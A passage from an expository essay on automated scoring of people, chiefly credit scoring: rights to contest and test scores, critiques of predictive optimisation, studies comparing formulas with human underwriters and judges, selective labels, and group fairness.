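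The gap is very large, but it can't show that access to evidence causes people to win. Lawyers turn away clients whose claims they can't prove. Defendants often settle when damaging documents are about to come out, and a strong case may both persuade a judge to order disclosure and succeed on its merits. Stewart acknowledges all of this and makes no causal claim. He also classified every case himself. When he reclassified 50 of them two weeks later, he gave the same answer about access in 47, which tests his consistency but not his judgement. Some of his totals differ slightly between tables. For example, the number of resolved cases without access is 11 in one table and 13 in another.

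His result also follows partly from how he classified the cases. In borderline cases, he recorded partial access if the challengers could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and no access if their claims stayed general. General claims tend to lose regardless of access. Some of the successes are also unlike an appeal by a refused borrower, such as Amazon's abandonment of an internal hiring tool after an audit.

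Stewart's case for giving people evidence ultimately rests on fairness. A challenger should lose because the evidence is against her, not because she couldn't obtain it. That argument would be just as strong if the success rates were closer together.

### A right to test the system

Stewart proposes letting anyone rejected by an automated system run altered versions of their application through it. Applicants would choose which facts to vary, whereas companies that already offer explanations such as "we would have approved you if your income were $5,000 higher" make that choice themselves. Applicants would have 30 days to request access, and could then make up to 50 tries on the version of the model that rejected them. The system would return scores and rankings without revealing its code.

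In his example, hiring software gives a 58-year-old engineer called Maria a score of 0.42, below the threshold of 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, and the score rises to 0.71. She would have grounds for appeal if a change turned a rejection into an acceptance or moved her by more than 15 percentile points. The employer would then have to justify the difference, and might succeed, because people can disagree about whether a detail ought to matter.

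Without the late payment, the woman's score would rise from 566 to 592, well above the cutoff of 574. If the record of that payment is wrong, the test shows that she lost the loan because of the error. If the record is right, she learns only that late payments count. A lower card balance, an older account or one fewer credit application would each also have put her above the cutoff, and a lender may reasonably consider all of them.

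Tests could be more valuable for newer credit models that draw on bank transactions. International Banker's *To Improve Financial Inclusion, AI-Powered Credit Models Must Be Transparent and Contestable* (2026) describes how such a model might reduce twelve months of account activity to measures such as average income and how much it fluctuates. A borrower would recognise a late payment that wasn't hers, but she might not notice a wrong figure for how much her income fluctuates. A test could at least show her whether that figure was worth checking.

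Applicants might also use the tests to game the score. Stewart replies that 50 tries reveal little about a system with many interacting inputs. This argument is weaker for credit, because an ordinary scorecard simply adds up points. On the woman's scorecard, eight altered applications would reveal every difference in points, provided she knew where each range began.

Citron and Pasquale have a better answer for lenders, which is that most signals of good credit are hard to fake. A borrower who pays down her card to gain 22 points does owe less on it. They concede that incidental signals are more vulnerable, because if everyone learned that the ideal number of credit accounts was four, the people most desperate for a loan might be the first to make sure they had four.

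### Errors that nobody appeals

All these rights depend on the affected person to read the notice, suspect a mistake, decide what to test and pursue the appeal, perhaps just after losing a loan or a benefit she was counting on. People with time, money and education are more likely to manage this, so a system that corrects errors only on appeal could become more accurate for them than for everyone else. Stewart accepts that most people may need professional help. He notes that trained testers, rather than home-seekers, carry out the tests that expose housing discrimination. He proposes standard tests that run on request, plain-language reports and publicly funded testing services, and expects these to reduce the problem without removing it.

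Even a capable and determined borrower would miss some errors. Suppose a faulty update overcharges 20,000 people by $30 a year. Together they lose $600,000 a year, but nothing in a single account looks odd, and hardly anyone has reason to spend an afternoon on an appeal. Jason Jia-Xi Wu argues more broadly that consumer finance law offers individual solutions to systemic inequalities. Even if every file were accurate and every appeal fair, people from poorer families could still have shorter credit histories and lower scores.

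Supporters of individual rights mostly reply that they never meant appeals to be the only safeguard. Kaminski and Urban want a right to contest decisions in addition to rules for whole systems. Citron and Pasquale would let the Federal Trade Commission examine scoring companies' data and code, and run hypothetical applicants through their models. A regulator can see patterns that a single applicant would usually miss. In 2023 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces US law against job discrimination, obtained a $365,000 settlement from iTutorGroup, whose hiring software had filtered out older applicants. Stewart writes that the agency's evidence came from examining the software's results across applicants.

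Audits can't replace appeals either, because a finding that one group fares 3% worse doesn't show whether a particular applicant was refused by mistake. Audits also only partly address Wu's argument. They can measure unequal results from accurate files, but someone still has to decide whether lenders must do anything about those results.

Appeals can also help the auditors, because individual challenges can bring systemic errors to light, as Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) note. Citron's calculation about the $40,000 expert depends on this, and on someone having a duty to look beyond the single case. A bureau that deletes the woman's late payment but keeps the name-matching rule that put it there will go on adding strangers' debts to other people's files.

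## The case against deciding about people by prediction

Suppose the bureau fixes its matching rule, the woman's late payment turns out to be genuine, and the lender gives her a prompt and careful appeal. Her score is still 566, and the lender still refuses all 100 people with that score to avoid the six who would default. Some critics object to this practice because they think certain decisions should not rest on forecasts of what individuals will do, however accurate the records and however good the appeals.

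### Predictive optimisation

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) defines the systems it criticises by three features: machine learning finds patterns in past cases, the resulting model predicts a future event in someone's life, and an organisation uses that prediction to decide about the person. The definition covers a college that picks applicants by their predicted first-year grades, but not one that admits everyone above a fixed test score or one whose software imitates its past admissions officers. An ordinary credit scorecard also fits, though it is a borderline case because the finished formula is so simple. The critique is meant to apply more strongly the more closely a system matches all three features.

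The team searched 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and studied eight that are widespread and have serious effects on people. The eight include COMPAS, which produces risk scores for American courts; the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps a Pennsylvania county decide which families to investigate for child maltreatment; and Upstart, an online lending platform. The table lists the team's seven objections, each with an example and a counterpart in lending.

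| Objection | Example | In lending |
|---|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | Advice on coursework does little for a student who is leaving college to move to another city | A higher interest rate can itself make default more likely |
| The formula predicts a stand-in for what matters | Optum's ImpactPro predicted patients' health costs, although the aim was to find those who needed care | A borrower who repays just after the data end looks the same as one who never repays |
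| The past cases differ from the new ones | Some courts use a bail formula where violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the formula's data | Lenders have repayment records only for people who got loans |
| Social outcomes are hard to predict | Epic claimed an AUC of at least 0.76 for its sepsis warning tool, and a later study found 0.63 | Upstart warns that its models may predict poorly in a bad economy |
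| Error rates differ between groups | COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones | Groups with different default rates raise the same problem |
| Proper appeals use up the savings | Families in Allegheny could not challenge scores that a software glitch had distorted, because they did not know about it | Upstart uses over 1,600 data points, which a reviewer would have to explain and check |
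| People adapt to the formula | A proposed kidney-transplant score would have given patients a reason to let their kidneys fail sooner | Some borrowers open store cards only to raise their scores |

The objection about decisions is the most fundamental, because it would apply even to a perfectly accurate formula. Suppose a college can tutor 100 students. One group of 100 has an 80% risk of dropping out, mostly because they are moving away, and tutoring would cut that to 78%. Another group of 100 has a 50% risk, which tutoring would cut to 30%. If the college uses a formula that correctly ranks students by risk, it will tutor the first group and prevent two dropouts, when it could have prevented 20 by tutoring the second.

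Jon Kleinberg and his co-authors had argued earlier that many policy problems need only a forecast, much as a person deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs to know only whether it will rain. In their main example, joint replacement, moving operations from the riskiest 10% of patients to healthier ones would avoid 10,512 operations on people who would soon die, but it would also delay surgery for 38,533 who would have lived. Wang and colleagues doubt that a forecast of death is enough here, since it leaves out how much each patient would gain from surgery. Using the forecast may still improve on the current allocation, because healthier patients would get the operations instead, but showing that would require some measure of benefit.

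Lending is more like the umbrella case than tutoring is, because a credit score estimates what will happen if the lender makes the loan, and that is most of what a lender protecting its own money needs to know. The score does not measure whether the loan would help the borrower.

### The burden of proof

At present, critics usually have to show that a system already in use does harm. Wang and colleagues would instead make developers justify a system before it is used, by answering 27 questions, at least two on each objection. Developers without satisfactory answers could not go ahead. The minimum standard comes from developers' own promises of accuracy, fairness and efficiency. Both versions of the paper put the burden on the developer, but the 2023 draft calls predictive optimisation "presumptively illegitimate", while the abstract published in 2024 says more mildly that it fails on its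 own terms.

The developer must prove more when a government decides, when people can't go elsewhere, when the consequences are severe, and when the decision imposes a burden instead of giving out an opportunity. Jailing someone before trial meets all four conditions. A personal loan from one of many competing lenders meets few of them, although those lenders may all buy the same credit file.

The team found at least partial evidence for all seven objections in all eight systems. This supports a general presumption less than it seems to, because the eight are not a random sample and the team did the grading. For Upstart, the only lender, the team claims concrete evidence for just one objection, the limits to prediction. Part of that evidence is Upstart's own warning about a bad economy, which a bank could also give about its loan officers.

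The test also compares a system with its developer's promises, but a comparison with whatever would replace it is often more useful. An underwriter would struggle with many of the 27 questions too. She has seen only the loans her bank made, can't foresee a recession, and may mistake a confident manner for reliability. Wang and colleagues partly allow for this by accepting that a flawed system may be legitimate if no alternative, including switching it off, would fix the flaws without causing other serious harm. Much of their case therefore depends on how good the alternatives are.

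### Conduct and resemblance

A forecast free of all seven flaws might still wrong the person it is about. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018) describes how people reacted to automated decisions such as a refused promotion. Many objected to the comparison with strangers, and one said of the rejected employee that "he isn't the same person". The philosopher Benjamin Eidelson gives this complaint a firmer basis. As *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022) summarises his view, wrongful discrimination fails to treat someone as an individual who can make her own decisions.

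The late payment in the woman's file is her own conduct, but the number of points she loses for it depends on how other people repaid. If past borrowers with old late payments had repaid more often, she would have lost fewer points.

*Fairness in Machine Learning* (2017) sets out Frederick Schauer's reply that all decisions about people generalise, even those that seem to consider the individual. A loan officer who trusts the woman after an interview is relying on past experience of people who talked as she did. A minimum driving age of 16 is also a generalisation, and it keeps many careful 15-year-olds off the road.

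Schauer's reply refutes the claim that only formulas generalise, but the purpose of a decision still matters. A court convicts someone for what he did, but if it jails him on a forecast, it takes away his liberty for something he may never do. Any decision to lend concerns the future, and a lender isn't punishing anybody. Eidelson's argument still gives lenders a reason to prefer a borrower's own payment record to facts such as where she went to college, which Upstart has used, even if their predictions become somewhat less accurate.

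### Reasons that citizens can assess

John Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) raises an objection about public power that would apply even if nobody minded being judged by statistical comparison. Danaher uses "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in decisions. He argues that public decisions are legitimate only if people can participate in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by leaving people less able to do either.

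Danaher's example is an Amazon warehouse where software puts each item wherever there is space. Workers know the purpose is efficiency, but they can't find anything without the software. He thinks citizens need more from a government. Someone facing a tax audit should be able to examine the factors behind it, not just be told that the system is good at finding evaders.

Danaher grants that algorithms may catch more tax evasion and could be less biased than officials, and he cites Meehl on their accuracy. He doubts that human review would solve the problem, because reviewers may be unable to follow a complex model. If only specialists can follow it, power passes to them.

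Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, replies that opacity alone doesn't make a government illegitimate. Opacity does so when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public, and Volkov doubts that such duties bind an algorithm in the relevant sense. This reply has less force where an agency chooses the software, because the agency still has those duties.

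A simpler problem for Danaher's argument is that some formulas are easy to understand. A legislature could print the woman's scorecard in a statute and debate every line, while a judge may be unable to explain why one defendant seemed dangerous. His argument therefore counts against secret or very complex models in government much more than against prediction itself. Private lenders don't need democratic approval for each refusal, though a borrower who can't avoid the credit bureaus has a similar interest in understanding them.

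### Poverty and shortages

Virginia Eubanks, in *Automating Inequality* (2018), and Cathy O'Neil, in *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016), ask whom scoring affects most. Eubanks studied the Allegheny tool, and Wang and colleagues draw on her account. The tool's data come largely from public services, so they include families who use a public clinic but not those who pay a private therapist. A high score may reflect either poverty or abuse, which call for very different responses. It also brings closer scrutiny, which makes the county more likely to remove the child, and removal is one of the outcomes the tool predicts.

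O'Neil describes a similar loop in credit. An employer who checks credit histories rejects an applicant with unpaid bills, and without the job she can't pay them. O'Neil also argues that wealthier people more often get a human decision while software handles the poor. Danaher reports a contrary suggestion by the legal scholar Tal Zarsky, that privileged people may prefer human discretion because its biases favour them. Scoring has also let lenders approve people whom the old knock-out rules excluded, so abolishing it would not necessarily help poorer borrowers.

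Eubanks's other concern is that ranking people for help can make a shortage look like a sorting problem. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) illustrates this with shelter data from a large North American city. It models a policy that houses families before single adults. With homes for only 5% of people, refugee claimants have a 5.5% chance of a home and everyone else 4.4%. A gap of about one percentage point may look negligible to an official, but it means refugee claimants are roughly a quarter more likely to get a home. Reserving 70% of the homes for families and 30% for single adults halves the relative gap, but only having enough homes for everyone would remove it.

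The model ranks people by family status, without forecasting anything. Its lesson is about how to set priorities when there is not enough for everyone, and it applies equally to some of the alternatives that critics of prediction recommend.

### Deciding without individual forecasts

Wang and colleagues' preferred alternative is a plain rule. When COVID-19 vaccines were scarce, American states gave them first to groups such as health workers and older people. Everyone could understand the categories, argue about them and estimate when their turn would come. The rule could also reward health workers for the risks they had taken, which a ranking by risk of death would not do. But well-organised groups can lobby for priority under such rules, and a sharp threshold treats similar people differently. States also used age partly because it predicts death from COVID-19, so the rule still relied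 on prediction, though about groups rather than individuals.

A partial lottery chooses at random among everyone who meets a minimum standard. It suits research grants or college places, where small differences in predicted success mean little. Wang and colleagues accept that it is a poor fit for bail, and Moon and Guha note that it may be indefensible when some people's needs are much more urgent than others'. A lender could draw lots among applicants just below its cutoff, but it would lose an average of about $70 on each winner with a score of 566.

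Other alternatives remove the need to choose between people. A city that feeds every pupil doesn't have to predict who will go hungry, and one that builds enough housing doesn't have to rank the homeless. Courts can send defendants reminders, which reduce missed hearings, instead of jailing those likely to miss them. These options cost money or take years, and until they are in place someone still has to allocate limited resources. A child-protection office can't investigate every call, and if it gives up its formula, its staff will make the predictions themselves.

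Lenders have less room to avoid prediction, because even charging everyone the same price requires a forecast of total losses. Suppose half of all applicants have a 2% risk of default and half have 18%, and a default costs $5,000. To break even on the whole group, the lender must earn about $556 on each repaid loan. Lending only to the safer half would require about $102 per repaid loan, so a rival that can identify those applicants will win them with a lower price. The first lender is left with the riskier half and must now earn about $1,098 per repaid loan. A government could prevent this by making every lender charge the same price, or by covering the losses from taxes, but then safer borrowers or taxpayers would pay for the defaults.

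The objections about stand-ins, unusual data, group errors, appeals and gaming apply to credit, and are reasons to build and check scores carefully. The arguments about punishment before the act and about public reasons apply mainly to the state, because it can use force and people can't leave it for a competitor.

### Where the three views part

The three views disagree partly about values, but each also depends on answers to factual questions.

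| Question | What depends on the answer |
|---|---|
| Accuracy: do scores predict better than the people they replace? | If they don't, the main argument for letting formulas decide fails. |
| Group fairness: can one score be fair to groups with different base rates? | If it can't, someone must choose which errors to accept, and greater consistency won't settle the choice. |
| Correction: do people find and fix the errors that affect them? | Enforceable rights are worth little if hardly anyone can use them. |
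| Human review: do reviewers catch a formula's mistakes? | If they mostly approve its answers or add mistakes of their own, review is a weak safeguard. |
| Shared scores: what happens when many organisations rely on the same one? | A person whom every lender refuses for the same reason has lost the choice that makes private scoring easier to defend. |
| Government: do lessons from lending hold for welfare agencies and courts? | If they don't, a good record in credit is no argument for scoring citizens. |

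## Do scores judge better than the people they replace?

The argument for letting a formula decide depends on accuracy, and in most of the 136 studies that Grove and colleagues pooled, formulas were as accurate as people or more accurate. But those studies compared forecasts, and a lender that adopts a score also changes who gets a loan and on what terms. To measure the effect of replacing people, researchers need records from before and after the switch, or ratings of the same cases by both people and software.

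### A car lender before and after scoring

At the end of June 2001, an American company that sold used cars on credit began scoring its customers. Most of them had FICO scores below 600, and almost a third had no bank account. *The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending* (Einav, Jenkins and Levin, 2009) compares the company's loans from 2000 with those from the year after scoring began.

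In 2000, staff at each dealership asked applicants about their income, work and debts, often without writing the answers down. They didn't look at credit bureau files, and every buyer had to make a down payment of at least $600. After the company switched to scoring, it ran each applicant's file through its own formula, asked the riskiest applicants for down payments of as much as $1,500, and let safer ones borrow more for newer cars. Interest rates stayed close to the legal maximum for everyone.

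Profit rose by about $1,000 per loan, on loans that averaged around $9,000. After scoring began, the share of high-risk applicants who bought a car fell from almost one in four to less than half that. The default rate among high-risk buyers fell from 70% to 62%. For every 100 high-risk applicants, the company went from about 24 buyers and 17 defaults to about 11 buyers and 7 defaults, so it avoided ten bad loans and lost three good ones.

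The formula did only part of this sorting. It identified the applicants who should pay more up front. The larger payment then deterred those who could barely raise the cash, and they tended to be the worst risks.

Among low-risk buyers, the default rate hardly changed. The company made more money from them by lending more and raising its markups. Their cars cost the company $431 more than before, and the buyers paid $1,125 more. The company profited from knowing which buyers it could safely sell more to, but that profit isn't evidence that the dealers had been turning away the wrong people.

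A before-and-after comparison can also reflect other changes. The economy weakened during the study, which should have made scoring look worse than it was, and the estimated gains did grow when the economists adjusted for local unemployment and house prices. A bigger problem is that the company acquired credit files, a formula and the freedom to vary the down payment all at once, so nobody knows how the dealers would have done with the files alone.

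The study also offers evidence on whether scoring reduces noise. Before scoring, some dealerships were far more profitable than others, mainly because fewer of their customers defaulted. If uneven judgement caused those differences, a shared formula should have narrowed them. Einav and colleagues found little sign of this in their 2009 draft, but the published version, *The impact of credit scoring on consumer lending*, reports that the differences shrank. The rise in profit is therefore better established than the gain in consistency.

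### Underwriters and software on the same mortgages

Freddie Mac made a more direct comparison, in which underwriters and software rated the same loans. *Automated Underwriting* (Gates, Waldron and Zorn, 2003) describes the test, which Gates and Zorn had carried out with Perry. It used nearly 1,000 mortgages from 1993 and 1994 that Freddie Mac had bought as part of an affordable housing programme. Underwriters rated each loan "accept" or "caution". The researchers then ran the loans through Freddie Mac's software, Loan Prospector, and checked which borrowers had fallen 90 days behind by mid-2001. The table shows the results for the 2000 version of the software, with a delinquency rate of 1 as the sample average.

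| Underwriters | Software | Share of loans | Relative delinquency rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Accept | 44.7% | 0.66 |
| Caution | Accept | 42.7% | 0.75 |
| Accept | Caution | 6.9% | 3.52 |
| Caution | Caution | 5.8% | 2.55 |

The software accepted 87% of the loans and the underwriters 52%. When the rows are weighted by size, the loans the software accepted went bad at 0.70 times the average rate, and those the underwriters accepted at 1.04 times. The loans the underwriters marked "caution" did slightly better than the ones they accepted, at 0.96 times, so on this sample their ratings predicted which loans would go bad about as well as chance.

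That is probably too harsh on underwriters in general. Every borrower in the sample had already qualified for a mortgage, so the test leaves out the applicants whom any competent underwriter would have refused. The row with the highest delinquency rate contains only about 70 loans. All three authors worked for Freddie Mac, which had promised a senator in 1996 that its software would be good for borrowers.

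The test also included the 1995 version of the software, which accepted 45% of the loans, fewer than the underwriters did. Those loans went bad at 21% of the average rate. Gates and colleagues attribute the later version's higher approval rate to better prediction, but some of the increase must come from a looser cutoff, because the loans the later version accepted went bad more than three times as often as those the 1995 version accepted.

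The software ranked borrowers well. Among loans from 1996 and 1997 in lower-income neighbourhoods, 16.1% of the riskiest tenth became seriously delinquent by the end of 2002, compared with about 0.1% of the safest tenth. These figures predate the national fall in house prices later in the decade. Almost all mortgage lenders now use automated underwriting for part of the job (Gao, Yi and Zhang, 2024, *Algorithmic Underwriting in High Risk Mortgage Markets*), which makes new comparisons with unaided underwriters difficult.

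### The outcomes nobody sees

Neither study could show whether people who never got a loan would have repaid one. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. A label is the recorded outcome, such as "repaid" or "defaulted".

Suppose 200 people with a recent late payment apply to a lender that still uses loan officers. The officers talk to all of them and approve the 50 who seem most reliable, of whom 5 default. Of the 150 they refuse, 45 would have defaulted, but nobody learns this. If all 200 had received loans, 50 would have defaulted, or 25%. A model builder who sees only the 50 approved loans concludes that people with a recent late payment have a 10% risk of default.

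Testing the model won't reveal the mistake, because the hold-out sample comes from the same approved loans. The model predicts that 10% will default, and 10% do. The lender discovers the problem only after it dismisses the officers and lets the formula approve everyone in the group, when 50 borrowers default instead of the expected 20.

A model fitted to the approved loans can also overstate the risk of all applicants. This could happen if the officers had refused people out of prejudice, because the refused applicants might then have repaid more often than the approved ones.

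Lenders have several partial remedies, which they call reject inference. They can give extra weight to approved borrowers who resemble refused applicants. This works if the officers relied only on facts in the file, but fails in the example above, where they learned something from the conversations. Lenders can also buy later credit files to see how refused applicants handled loans from other companies, but those loans may have had different terms, and some applicants will not have got one.

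The most reliable remedy is to approve some applicants at random from below the cutoff. If the woman's lender approved 3,000 applicants with her score, it would expect to lose about $70 on each, or around $210,000 in total, and it would learn their default rate to within about one percentage point. But about 180 of them would probably default, which would harm them too.

### The bail simulation

Bail raises the same problem. A judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, and a defendant in jail has no chance to miss a court date or commit a crime outside. Jon Kleinberg and four co-authors addressed this in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018) by relying on the way courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so that strict and lenient judges see similar defendants.

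Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of them miss court. A strict judge with a similar caseload releases 80 of 100, and 15 miss court. The researchers take the lenient judge's 90 and count as jailed the ten with the highest risk scores from the formula. If six of those ten missed court, the remaining 80 include 12 who did. Using the formula this way jails as many people as the strict judge did, with 12 people missing court instead of 15, and the comparison relies only on observed outcomes.

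Kleinberg's team used several methods to deal with missing outcomes and estimated that a formula could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Every category of crime fell in the simulations, including violent crime, and racial disparities could fall at the same time.

These gains are large, but no court had achieved them. The method in the example can only simulate making a lenient judge stricter. To simulate releasing people whom even lenient judges jailed, researchers have to estimate what those people would have done. Those judges might have known something about them that is missing from the data, as the loan officers did in the earlier example. The simulations also assume that judges would follow the formula, and that it predicts everything judges ought to care about when they set bail.

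### COMPAS against people recruited online

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, compared the COMPAS risk score with people who had little or no experience of criminal justice. They recruited 400 people online and showed each one short descriptions of 50 real defendants. The participants were right 62% of the time about who would reoffend within two years, and COMPAS was right 65%. A formula with two inputs also nearly matched COMPAS, which has 137. Those two were age and number of prior convictions, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018).

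A court that pays for COMPAS has reason to be annoyed by this result. A rule with two inputs is still a formula, though, and Dawes would have expected it to do well. The participants are the serious challenge to formulas, because they almost matched COMPAS without any training.

The participants did have help that judges lack, since each description gave only a few facts, most of them strong predictors, and they found out after every answer whether they had been right. Lin, Jung and colleagues repeated the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020) and got nearly the same result, with people right 64% of the time and COMPAS 65%. The researchers then changed the conditions, using 645 participants in all.

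When participants predicted arrests for violent crime without feedback, they were right only 60% of the time, compared with 89% for COMPAS. But only 11% of the defendants were arrested for violent crime, so answering "no" every time would also have scored 89%. The participants' main mistake was to expect far too much violence, although the researchers had told them the base rate.

A ranking test avoids this problem. In one set of cases, 9% of the people returned to prison, and participants saw ten extra facts about each person, such as work history and drug use. The half that participants ranked as riskier included 58% of those who returned, compared with 50% expected by chance. The riskier half included 74% when ranked by the LSI-R, an existing risk score, and 80% when ranked by the researchers' own regression. The extra facts improved the regression's rankings but hardly helped the participants,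 much as interviews had not helped Meehl's counsellors.

None of the participants were judges, and reading a description is different from seeing a defendant in court. Scientific American reported that members of the earlier team disputed the new findings, but in both studies neither people nor formulas came close to perfect prediction. Together, the studies suggest that people can match a formula when a few facts are enough and someone corrects them constantly. Few judges or loan officers work under those conditions. A loan officer, for example, may not learn for a year or more that a borrower will default.

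### Predicting a child's grades six years ahead

Beating people is a low standard if people predict badly. The Fragile Families Challenge tested how well anyone could predict with excellent data and modern methods. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, by Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, describes how 160 teams worked with data from a long-running study of American children born around 2000. The teams used thousands of facts about each family, covering the child's birth to age nine, to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's grades and whether the family had been evicted.

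The best predictions were only slightly better than those of a simple regression with four inputs chosen by an expert, according to Princeton Insights' *How predictable are life trajectories?* (2020). The teams' predictions were also much closer to one another than to the truth, so the choice of method made little difference.

For grades, the best model had an R² of 0.19, meaning that its average squared error was 19% smaller than the error from predicting the average grade for every child. Since the square root of 0.81 is 0.9, its typical error was only about 10% smaller. An R² of 0.19 corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.44, almost the same as the 0.45 that Meehl's clerk achieved for the Minnesota men with two numbers and no computer. The clerk had the easier task, because he used high-school rank to predict grades only a term or so ahead.

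Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families to find out why the models had done so poorly. They divide the error into two parts:

expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error comes from differences between people whose recorded facts are identical. If half of such a group get a grade average of 2 and half get 4, the best prediction for everyone is 3, and it is wrong by 1 each time. Learning error is the extra error from failing to find that best prediction, for example because the sample is too small.

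The interviews turned up many sources of irreducible error. A girl the researchers call Bella had a stable early childhood, but her father died after the data collection at age nine, her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school. A boy called Charles was at an online school and spent one term, the one the study recorded, working in the basement, where he played video games. The model predicted an average of 3.15, and he got 1.75. His mother then banned him from the basement, and his grades recovered.

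No model, teacher or social worker could have predicted either event at age nine, so the Challenge doesn't show that people would have predicted better. It supports Wang and colleagues' objection that social outcomes are hard to predict, and it should worry any agency that plans to choose children for special treatment years in advance.

### What a newer credit model could add

The distinction between the two kinds of error also helps in judging newer credit models. Suppose the woman's lender replaces its scorecard with a machine-learning model that uses the same credit file. A high card balance might be a worse sign in a short credit history than in a long one. A simple sum of points can't account for that, but the new model could, which would reduce learning error. It still couldn't distinguish between two people with identical files. A scorecard with about a dozen characteristics, built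 from many thousands of past loans, may have little learning error left to remove.

Bank transactions are different because they add new facts. Suppose six of 100 applicants with a score of 566 would default. Bank records show that 50 of the 100 have steady incomes, and only one of those 50 would default. Their risk is 2%, below the lender's break-even point of just under 5%, so the lender can approve all 50 and earn an average of $145 on each. It still refuses the other 50, whose risk is 10%, although 45 of them would have repaid. The benefit depends on how well the new facts separate people who had the same score.

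More facts also require more past cases to learn from. Lundberg and colleagues point out that adding inputs lowers irreducible error but can raise learning error, because the number of possible combinations grows quickly. A lender with millions of loans can make good use of more inputs than the Challenge teams, who had 12,942 facts about each child but only 2,121 children's grades to learn from.

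Selective labels make the gain over a plain scorecard hard to measure. If a lender tests a new model on its existing loans, every borrower in the test has already passed the old cutoff. The test can show whether the model identifies bad risks among those borrowers, but not how many of the people refused at 566 would have repaid. Supporters of bank data most hope to help the people who were refused. An AUC from one lender is also a poor guide to another's, because it is easier to rank applicants by risk when they range from very safe to very risky.

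### Why missed payments are easier to predict

Lundberg and colleagues expect most life outcomes to be hard to predict, with two likely exceptions: outcomes only a very short time away, and outcomes that a person's own past record predicts well. Both exceptions apply to credit to some extent. A scorecard usually looks 18 to 24 months ahead, which leaves less time for a death or an illness than the six years in the Challenge. Borrowers also make payments every month, so a credit file may contain dozens of earlier examples of the behaviour the lender wants to predict.

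Accurate records of outcomes help too. A lender knows whether a payment arrived, even if a bureau sometimes attaches the record to the wrong person. Reoffending is harder to observe. An arrest depends partly on what the police do, so a formula can predict arrests accurately and still be wrong about who commits crimes. For this reason, *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts using a national database* used convictions instead of arrests, even though this misses crimes that never led to a conviction.

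Even with these advantages, repayment is hard to predict. In the first year of scoring at the car lender, only 50% of borrowers in the safest third repaid in full, compared with 31% in the riskiest third. The difference was still valuable to the company. Almost everyone who applied had a bad credit record, so the formula had to distinguish between people whom an ordinary FICO score would have grouped together.

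The woman's lender could also use the 3,000 random approvals to find out how much its own score adds. Before making the loans, it could ask one group of underwriters to rate every applicant from the credit file, ask a second group to interview them as well, and run a model that uses bank transactions. Two years later, it could compare both sets of ratings and the model with its scorecard on people it would normally have refused. If the interviewers ranked them better than the scorecard did, the lender would have a good reason to start phoning applicants like her.

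## Can one score be fair to different groups?

A scorecard treats identical files identically, which is part of the case for letting a formula decide. That case weakens if a score can still make more mistakes about one group than another, because someone then has to choose which mistakes to accept. In 2003 Congress ordered a study of how credit scoring affects different groups, and the Federal Reserve Board delivered it four years later.

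Credit files omit race, so the Board's economists matched about 300,000 of them with Social Security records. The *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* ranked everyone by score on a scale from 0 to 100. White people averaged about 54, Hispanic people 38 and Black people 26.

Such a gap could arise if some entries in the file stood in for race. Suppose loans from finance companies had no bearing on repayment, but Black borrowers had more of them and also defaulted more often for other reasons. A model would then wrongly take points off for those loans. To check for this, the economists rebuilt their own model using only the files of white borrowers, among whom no entry could stand in for race. The scores hardly changed. The Board concluded that the models were not biased against any demographic group, a finding that KDnuggets' *Patterns in credit payment histories* (2007) described as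 likely to be controversial.

The economists also compared people with the same score. Black borrowers later missed payments somewhat more often than their scores predicted, and Asian borrowers less often. Calibrating the scores perfectly for each group would therefore have lowered Black borrowers' scores. But the comparison can't explain the difference, because a borrower who pays more for the same loan is more likely to fall behind, and credit files don't record income, savings or a lost job. Calvin Bradford described flaws in the study in a commentary on the economists' journal article, *Credit Scoring and Its Effects on the Availability and Affordability of Credit*.

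### Thin files

A score can be calibrated and still serve a group badly if its members' credit files hold little information. Suppose a lender breaks even at a default risk of just under 5%, and two groups of 100 applicants each contain 50 people with a 2% risk and 50 with a 10% risk. The first group has long credit files, so the score separates the halves and the lender approves the safer 50. The second group has thin files, with few accounts or short histories, so the score can't separate the halves. It gives everyone the average risk of 6%, and the lender refuses all 100.

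Both sets of scores are calibrated, and the same share of people in each group would default (the base rate). Yet the lender refuses 45 of the 94 good payers in the first group and all 94 in the second. Noise in the score can produce that difference without any prejudice.

Noise pulls people's estimated risk towards their group's average, which harms safe borrowers only if that average is above the lender's cutoff. If the two halves of a group with thin files had risks of 2% and 6%, the lender would estimate everyone's risk at 4% and approve them all, including the riskier half.

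Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson's *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), a study of the US mortgage market, found that widely used credit scores predict default less precisely for groups that lenders have historically underserved. Most of this imprecision came from the data in borrowers' credit files rather than the scoring formula, so including each borrower's group in the model would have removed little of it. In their simulation of the market, making scores equally precise for everyone roughly halved the gap in approval rates between groups.

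That estimate depends on how well the simulation captures real lenders, but it suggests that adding useful records, such as rent payments, could help. The most useful record is a repaid loan, which refused applicants can't easily get.

### Why the measures conflict

Better records would leave a second problem if groups really do default at different rates. Alexandra Chouldechova set it out in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), using three measures of a lender's decisions:

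- The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted.
- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of defaulters whom the lender approves.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of good payers whom it refuses.

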